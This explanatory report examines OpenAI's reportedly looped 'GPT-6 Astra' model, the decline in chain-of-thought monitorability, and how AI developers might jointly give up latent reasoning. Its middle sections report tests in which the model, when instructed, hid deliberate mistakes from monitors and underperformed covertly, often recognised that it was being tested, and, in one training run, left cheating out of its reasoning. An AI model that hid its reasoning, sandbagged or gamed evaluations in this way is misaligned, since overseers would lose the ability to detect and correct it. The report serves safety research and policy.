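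Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. He thought this would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

Adler's red line was only a shared expectation. In a 2025 paper that Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but they set no limit on loops or depth. Adler could therefore think OpenAI had crossed the line while OpenAI believed it had stayed well inside it.

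Some of the alarm probably came from confusion about the design. Kahn describes a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer, but a looped model can still write out a chain of thought. His description is closer to Coconut. He also cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, whereas the SMELT comparison found savings of about 7 to 18% in training. OpenAI hasn't published how much Astra gained from the loops, so outsiders can't estimate what the company would have lost by leaving them out.

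### Why Pachocki's answer reassured some people

Pachocki replied on September 2, a few hours after the article came out. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

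*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains why this was good news. The number of layers a model runs between one token and the next matters much more for monitoring than whether some of them repeat. A 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model. The post's guess, based on Pachocki's statement, is that Astra uses three or four loops. The post also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors on one sabotage benchmark, which implies that doubling the layers makes little difference.

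Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true". He later called Pachocki's clarification great news, but still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better tools for aligning and interpreting models.

Another estimate in the same post is less comforting. The author had worked on a study of how long a student would need for the maths problems that a model can solve without written reasoning. Among open models, about 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of this time. Doubling the layers would then multiply the time by

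2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2.

The author isn't very confident in the 1.3 figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones would. But if the figure is even roughly right, a factor of two could make a big difference to what a model can do without writing anything down.

GPT-4 is also an odd choice for comparison, because it dates from 2023 and people wanted to know how much had changed since OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would fit Pachocki's statement, even though Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

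### Greenblatt's questions

Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but thought it left the most important questions unanswered. One was whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training. Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low for now and could turn up later.

Research on small models gives mixed evidence about such a dial. Geiping's model could use more loops than it normally ran in training. But a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. With 318 million parameters, their ordinary looped models got worse at between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. These results come from a summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author, who hadn't read most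 of the papers. Whether Astra has a usable dial depends on how OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it does.

Greenblatt also asked whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in a later training run. The trend among published models is mildly reassuring. Loopie, the largest looped model in the post's summary, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops. If two to four loops remain the most efficient choice, companies have little reason to use hundreds. But nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model. A company could also do most of a looped model's training with few loops and add more at the end, whereas making an ordinary model deeper requires extra compute throughout training. The post's author therefore thinks someone is much more likely to build an extremely deep looped model than an equally deep ordinary one.

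His remaining question was whether Astra showed an unusually large jump in what it could do without readable reasoning. OpenAI answered this in its system card the day after Pachocki's reply.

### What the tests found

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. The clearest numbers compare Astra with Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
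|---|---|---|
| Student time for maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the form of its reasoning that the model followed (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate mistakes that a monitor caught from the reasoning alone, after researchers told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

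The first row means that Astra, answering immediately, solved about half of the competition problems that would take a student 30.9 minutes. The 30.9-minute figure is 8.6 times Sol's. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result, though AISI's later tests also found a large jump. OpenAI's tests found that Astra could complete many more tasks with its reasoning switched off, and the company has no plans to offer that setting to customers. Constantin quotes Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and that this was "extremely concerning".

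The second row shows controllability, which OpenAI measured by giving the models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. The percentages cover chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored only 1.7%.

When nobody asked Astra to evade anything, its reasoning was still less informative than Sol's, mostly because there was less of it. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, but much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. Monitors did better with Astra when they saw only its actions, but generally did worse when they saw everything. AISI found that people could usually still understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and contained more phrases with no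 clear meaning.

Most of the alarming results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection, so the results measure what it can do, not how often it would try. In several of these tests, monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage, but they did badly at catching deliberate underperformance, since a deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so.

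One result suggests that Astra's limited depth still gives some protection. OpenAI gave it a programming job and a secret maths problem that normally took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Whenever Astra solved the secret problem, a monitor that saw everything detected it. Astra apparently couldn't do this much reasoning without leaving readable traces, as one would expect if its depth is limited. A model with unlimited latent reasoning might have solved the problem undetected.

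OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model to be better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model recognises that it may be in one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't think the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Being able to read a model's reasoning matters more to a developer when behavioural tests provide less evidence.

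### Pachocki's reasons for the decline

Pachocki wrote in his September 6 essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. The first is that private reasoning increasingly overlaps with output that developers have to supervise. The second is that models are getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. The third is that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

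The last two causes match the jumps in controllability and unwritten maths, and none of the three involves loops. He hoped OpenAI could still make chains of thought more informative, but expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their monitoring.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Astra's architectural changes probably didn't cause the increase in its controllability, which is its ability to control its own reasoning. OpenAI was "quite confident" that they were not specifically responsible. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas six months earlier OpenAI had found that further training tended to make previous models worse at controlling their reasoning. This suggests that something changed in the training, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. High controllability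 is also not unique to Astra. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

The loops may still have improved Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's confident statement in the system card covered only controllability. OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-authored, lists "some architectural changes" among the causes of better unwritten reasoning, though its summary doesn't name them. Pachocki could be right that monitoring would be getting harder without any change in architecture, but Astra's architecture could still have had an effect.

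The public figures don't show how much of the increase came from depth. Assuming the 1.3 rule is right and loops count as much as new layers, depth alone would raise the time from 3.6 minutes to about 22 if Astra is twice as deep as Sol, which is most of the way to 30.9. If Astra is only 1.3 times as deep, depth would raise the time to about 7 minutes, and if the two models are equally deep, it would explain none of the increase. Better pretraining and any leaked test problems would have to explain the rest.

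OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the depth of both models, or the results of Astra with different numbers of loops. For now, the evidence stands roughly like this:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra reuses layers in a loop | The Information's unnamed source |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, which outsiders can't check |
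| It uses three or four loops | A blogger's guess from that statement |
| It can reason much further without text than Sol | Tests by AISI and OpenAI |
| The loops caused part of that jump | Plausible, but nobody has shown it publicly |
| OpenAI could cheaply add more loops | Unknown |

Reports leave some doubt about whether Astra is a looped transformer. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which seems to concede that it used some. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story and says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. European regulators may know more, because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a description of each new model's architecture.

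OpenAI did well on measurement by the standards of the 2025 paper. It ran a large set of monitorability tests, let AISI run others, and published bad results on the day of release. The paper also asked developers to explain any decision to release a model whose architecture made its reasoning harder to read, but OpenAI has explained very little about Astra's design.

### What happened next

OpenAI has since added other kinds of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which it published on October 29, 2026, describes an internal system whose first layer uses probes to read a model's activations. An AI reviewer, an investigating agent and further automated checks come next, and people respond to serious cases. This makes OpenAI somewhat less dependent on written reasoning, though the probes would have to work well on reasoning that nobody can read any other way.

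The trend continued with the next model, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra was better than the old one at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. It behaved about as well on most alignment tests. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the new Astra was both harder to monitor and more useful for building its successors. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the problem, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

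Other companies have said less about latent reasoning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, wrote that a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth didn't worry him much, but that a gradual move towards large numbers of loops would. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, covers a separate danger, that of grading the reasoning. In a small training run that Google didn't use for any product, the share of cheating that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

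draganover notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. By early December, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a limit on how deeply its models may reason without text.

Some of the strongest calls for a limit came from inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, who worked there at the time, wrote that the day a frontier company trained a large recurrent model, or one that people otherwise couldn't monitor, would be among the darkest in the current AI era. He said Astra was not such a model and that he would love companies to commit to never building one.

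### A limit without a number

OpenAI promised not to let its ability to monitor its models fall below a limit, which it did not name, unless it had new evidence of alignment. Eleven weeks later, it published results showing that GPT-6.2 Astra was harder to monitor in some tests. Outsiders can't tell whether this broke the promise. Astra might be well within the limit or just within it, or OpenAI might have decided that its newer evidence of alignment justified going past it.

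Pachocki's factor of two described existing models and did not set a limit for future ones. To work as a limit, it would need a fixed starting point. If OpenAI let each new model be twice as deep as the one before, the fifth model after Astra would be 32 times as deep as Astra, though no single increase would look large. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would stay fixed, but OpenAI would have to tell evaluators how deep GPT-4 is.

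If OpenAI had promised in 2025 that none of its models would be more than twice as deep as GPT-4, The Information's story would have raised only the factual question of whether Astra exceeded that limit. An evaluator with access to the design could have answered it in an afternoon, and Adler and Pachocki would have had much less to disagree about.

If Pachocki's figure is right, though, Astra would have passed that test despite its 8.6-fold jump in the maths it can do without writing anything down. To catch the jump, OpenAI would have needed a second limit, on what a model can do without writing. With a limit of 10 minutes, for example, Sol would have passed AISI's test and Astra would have failed. OpenAI would then have had to find out before the release whether leaked problems had inflated Astra's score.

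## Would competing developers keep such a promise?

Competing developers would probably keep a promise to give up a method if the method was worth little to them and their rivals would soon notice a breach. If the method was valuable and easy to use in secret, each company would be tempted to cheat, even if they would all be better off keeping the promise. AI companies have kept some voluntary promises for years, but they have also weakened or dropped promises as competition grew. The accord that six of them signed in September 2026 doesn't rule out any research method. In the United States, antitrust law also makes it risky for rivals to agree on such a promise.

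### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often compare the race to build advanced AI to a prisoner's dilemma. In the story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would have received shorter sentences if both had stayed silent. In a different game, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should go after the stag if they expect the other to, and otherwise chase a hare.

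Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. One of them puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

To compare the choices, suppose this country values extinction at 0 and survival at 1 if it leads, 0.3 if its rival leads and 0.65 if they share power. These values are invented. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

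| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.31 |

A country does better by waiting if its rival waits (0.585, against 0.5 for rushing) and by rushing if its rival rushes (0.31, against 0.12 for waiting). Neither country needs a treaty or special goodwill to wait, as long as it believes the other will wait too.

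That belief has to be fairly strong. If *q* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when

0.585*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*) > 0.5*q* + 0.31(1 − *q*),

which means *q* has to be above about 69%. With five rivals, each 90% likely to wait, the chance that all of them wait is only 59%. Pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warns, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a good reason to rush itself.

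The example also depends on how much waiting helps. If waiting reduced the risk only to 30%, both countries would get 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 by waiting. That is still better than 0.31, but a country could get 0.5 by rushing while the other waited, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma.

Neither game describes a country that doesn't believe in the danger at all. Such a country would expect a payoff of 1 from rushing alone and 0.65 from sharing power, so it would rush whatever its rival did. It would also expect 0.65 on average if both rushed, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to wait. Carlsmith mentions this kind of player as a reason the real situation could be worse than either game.

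### When the promise covers one method

Giving up a single method lowers the stakes but may not make the promise easier to keep. Suppose two companies each earn 100 when neither uses latent reasoning. A company that uses it earns 4 more and costs its rival 3. The method also makes a serious accident more likely, at an expected cost of 2 to each company.

| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival uses the method |
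|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the promise** | 100 | 95 |
| **Company uses the method** | 102 | 97 |

Using the method earns a company 2 more whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 97 instead of 100. In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes while its rival waits faces an extra 40% risk of its own extinction, which is enough to deter it from rushing. A company that uses the method bears only a small part of the danger, and the rest falls on its rival and the public. The smaller game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although the larger one was a stag hunt.

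But if cheating gains a company little, a small penalty can deter it. Here the gain is 2, so the penalty would have to be just over 2.5 if the chance of discovery was 80%, or more than 8 if it was 25%. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or employees who resign. A company that valued readable reasoning enough for its own purposes would keep the promise without any penalty.

Both the gain and the harm would be hard for anyone to measure. If the company's next model did well, outsiders couldn't tell whether latent reasoning or better data was the reason. The company's own staff might also convince themselves that the added danger was close to zero, since usually nothing bad would happen right away.

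Companies also face this choice repeatedly. A company that breaks its promise this year may lose its rival's cooperation next year, which can make keeping the promise worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A model of two companies

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. They finished the paper twelve days after Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier.

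In their model, each company can change its speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning something like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

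exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α is greater than β.

A company therefore gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival. "Pacing" means advancing at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety does.

In the simplest case, the disaster rate above the safety level is a constant, λ. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is lower than that, both expect to earn more by racing and have no reason to cooperate. This can be true even if a disaster would be terrible for everyone else, because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits.

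A leading company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. It will slow down alone only if λ is even higher.

| Disaster rate λ | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing doesn't last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
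| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing; racing at all times doesn't last |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, it covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1. If safety research advanced faster, at *g* = 0.9, the row would cover rates from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company gives up less by keeping to the pace of safety research.

Companies can sustain pacing with a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each paces as long as the other always has, and races forever once either stops. In the middle range, the threat to race is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Neither company stops pacing, because the short-term gain would be smaller than the loss from the race that followed.

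Pacing can fail even when a disaster is fairly likely. If capability is already far above the safety level, existing AI models stay dangerous throughout a pause, and companies would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, so they may prefer to race. In the model, companies can therefore become less willing to stop as the gap between capability and safety grows.

Secrecy can also make pacing fail. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see each other's progress only after a delay, for example because a company uses a model internally before releasing it. A company can then race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

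The longest delay the companies could tolerate depends heavily on the danger. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.61 units of time for a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a rate of 0.6. One unit is the time a racing company would need to multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stood still. If that took two years, the maximum delay would be about 15 months at the higher disaster rate and two months at the lower one.

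Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. An outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each company, could shorten or remove the delay.

### From overall speed to a single method

The model concerns overall speed, but its basic comparison can also apply to a single method. Suppose a method makes development 5% faster. With α = 2 and β = 1, giving it up would reduce the two companies' growth by 0.05 × (2 − 1) = 0.05. Both would gain from a promise to give it up if the method added more than 0.05 to the disaster rate. A fairly small danger can therefore justify giving up a method that adds little speed.

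Breaches are harder to detect when developers give up a single method than when they pause generally. When a company releases a much better model, its rivals can see how capable it is, so any delay in detecting a breach of a general pause ends at release. They can't see the architecture, though, and the public learned about Astra's reported loops only from an unnamed source. A promise about architecture therefore requires someone to inspect designs.

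The grim trigger is also a poor way to enforce a promise about a single method. A company that responded to a breach by adopting latent reasoning would make its own models harder to oversee. A false report could end the promise for good, and Pachocki was worried in September that confused reporting about Astra might start a race. A safer response would be for companies to have an evaluator check the report first and, if the breach was real, suspend the promise for a limited time.

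Giving up a single method is in one respect easier than a general pause. If companies act early, they can withdraw a latent-reasoning model and go back to one that people can monitor, without waiting years for safety research to catch up.

The most doubtful assumption may be that both companies know the disaster rate. Researchers disagree about whether a few loops matter at all, and a company that thinks they add no risk will see no reason to give them up. Better evidence about a method's dangers could therefore help companies keep a promise as well as choose one.

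### How AI companies have treated earlier promises

In June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles after thousands of employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google also let the Pentagon contract lapse. In February 2025, it removed the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development.

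Google's list lasted more than six years. During the year before Google removed it, OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses, and Meta and Anthropic made their models available to American defence agencies. This looks like a stag hunt in which one player stops cooperating because others have, although Google may have had other reasons, such as the growing value of defence contracts. Google didn't need anyone's permission to change its principles, and did so by publishing a new version.

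At least Google changed the list openly. Rivals can respond to an open withdrawal, and they would have more time to do so if the promise required notice. For example, a company might promise to give a year's public notice before starting to train a latent-reasoning model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the notice period would remove most of the head start that makes breaking away attractive.

Promises to stop development have often been weak from the beginning. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Twelve companies later published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored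 highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so a promise to pause would be hard to break. These frameworks also didn't make clear who would have the final say. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

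Low scores are perhaps natural in such a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and companies may do more than they put in writing. But technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Several companies assessed their risks relative to their competitors'. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. This condition resembles the grim trigger, and it protects a careful company from being the only one to bear the burden of safeguards. But if every company has such a condition, a single careless release could lead them all to lower their standards. A promise to give up a method would be more likely to hold if only a confirmed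 breach released the other developers from it.

### The White House accord

The newest joint promise is a one-page document about AI in general, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the document's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

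The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

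The accord at first had no deadlines, but the White House announced some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

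The companies will probably meet most of these deadlines, because hiring an auditor costs them very little. Meeting them would be little evidence that the companies would also give up a method that made their models better. The accord could still help with a later promise, since an auditor already inside a company could also check the depth of its models. But the auditors report to each company's own board. To reassure a rival, an auditor would have to tell someone outside the company whether the company had kept its promise.

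### Promising alone

A company can restrain itself without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Carlsmith describes two ways to do this. "Burning a lead" means using an advantage over competitors to gain time for safety, and "dropping out of the race" means slowing down even though this will put the company behind.

A company that is ahead of its rivals could keep such a promise for quite a long time if it gave up only one method. Suppose it has a six-month lead, and giving up latent reasoning sets it back two months a year. It could keep the promise for three years before a rival caught up. If the setback turned out to be twelve months a year, the lead would be gone in six months.

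One developer's promise doesn't stop others from using the method, so it removes only part of the danger. But it may still influence them. In a stag hunt, each player needs to be fairly sure that the others will cooperate, and a company that has visibly given something up is more convincing than one that has only called for cooperation. The company could also publish what it learns about making readable models as good as the alternatives, which would make it easier for other developers to give up the method too.

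Many people inside the companies doubt that one company's restraint is enough. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### Agreeing with rivals

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei published his essay on September 12, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to a deal that would leave subscribers with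 worse products than competition would have.

The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down or to companies asking the government for regulation. This is a problem for anyone trying to organise a stag hunt, because the natural first step is a conditional promise, such as "we will give up this method if you do", which is also the statement most likely to look like an offer to make an agreement.

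Calling the agreement a safety measure may not protect it from competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous structures, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Agreements to limit technology can be illegal too. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

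An agreement about one method would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a general slowdown. The companies would still compete on price and capability, and could use any other method to improve their models. They could also argue that customers get a better product if someone can check its reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes a debate over whether existing law already allows genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer agency guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks that companies have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

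Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. They could, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. But such a letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

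A special antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt in Congress, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed their request, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

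These critics mostly object to a broad exemption for slowing down, but a promise about latent reasoning could draw a similar complaint. If looping lets a small model perform like a larger one, it is especially useful to a challenger that can't afford as many chips. The biggest companies would lose less by banning it, and might gain. An independent body that chose which methods to ban and published its reasons would be more credible than a private meeting of the market leaders.

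### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Developers of open-weight models could make the promises about architecture that are easiest to check, because anyone can examine the models they release. For example, the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 could promise now to keep their models' depth far below that of a latent-reasoning model.

A developer's promise covers only what that developer does, so it wouldn't prevent other people from changing a model after its release. Someone could download the model and add loops or train it to reason in its internal numbers, though the further training would cost money and nobody has shown that it would work well at the largest scale.

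Chinese groups have published some of the recent research on looping. ByteDance researchers helped build Ouro, and Nanbeige4.2 is also Chinese. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, which makes any method that saves computation more attractive to them. They may therefore give up more than their American competitors by making the same promise.

American companies could still make the promise first if the method offered only a small advantage. If Chinese developers gained 10% in efficiency from loops, that alone probably wouldn't put them ahead of a company with far more computing power. But if the gain were tenfold, American companies would be unlikely to keep the promise without an agreement between the two governments.

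Carlsmith regards international restraint as the hardest case, because no world government exists to enforce it and creating one would bring its own dangers. He points instead to tools countries already use, including treaties, international inspectors and export controls. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, restraint would again depend on whether each side could find out fairly quickly what the other was doing. Open-weight releases would help, but each country would also need to know about the other's secret models.

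### Turning a promise into law

Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country. Governments often solve problems in which each company would act more responsibly if its competitors had to do the same. He would ban dangerous AI development unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. A law against particular methods would require much less of developers.

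Companies can already give a promise some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. A developer that wrote "no more than N steps without readable text" into its framework might be liable if it exceeded that limit, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, so it couldn't keep the change secret for long.

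A fine of $1 million is tiny for a company that spends billions on training. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $100,000. Enforcing published promises could also encourage companies to promise less, or to hedge even more often with phrases like "may consider".

Federal consumer law might add a larger penalty. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. A company that told customers its model reasoned only in text, while secretly using latent reasoning, might face a similar case.

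A law that named the method would also bind companies that had never promised anything. It would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with one another. It would also reduce the central doubt in a stag hunt, since each company would have a better reason to expect its rivals to hold back.

The White House accord suggests that its measures might eventually become laws or regulations. Those measures concern audits and oversight, which Congress would find much easier to write into law than a definition of latent reasoning that stayed useful for five years. Congress could let an agency set the step limit and revise it as the evidence changes. Companies would then lobby the agency over the limit, and those already using latent reasoning would have the most to lose from a low one. That is a reason to pass the law before any large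 developer depends on latent reasoning.

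## How does giving up one direction compare with a general pause?

Developers lose much less by giving up one research direction than by pausing generally. But giving up one direction hardly slows overall AI development, so most of the dangers of more capable models keep growing. A pause would hold back all of those dangers, including any that nobody has noticed yet. It would also need much more political support and probably an agreement between the United States and China, which might last only a few years. Developers and governments could combine the two approaches, and some pause proposals already include bans on particular kinds of research.

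### What the pause proposals would stop

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer paused. In October 2025, the institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. This ban would have no fixed end, but companies could keep building less capable systems.

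A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Even DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. People could keep using existing AI models, but developers couldn't train new ones on the same scale, and the halt could last for decades.

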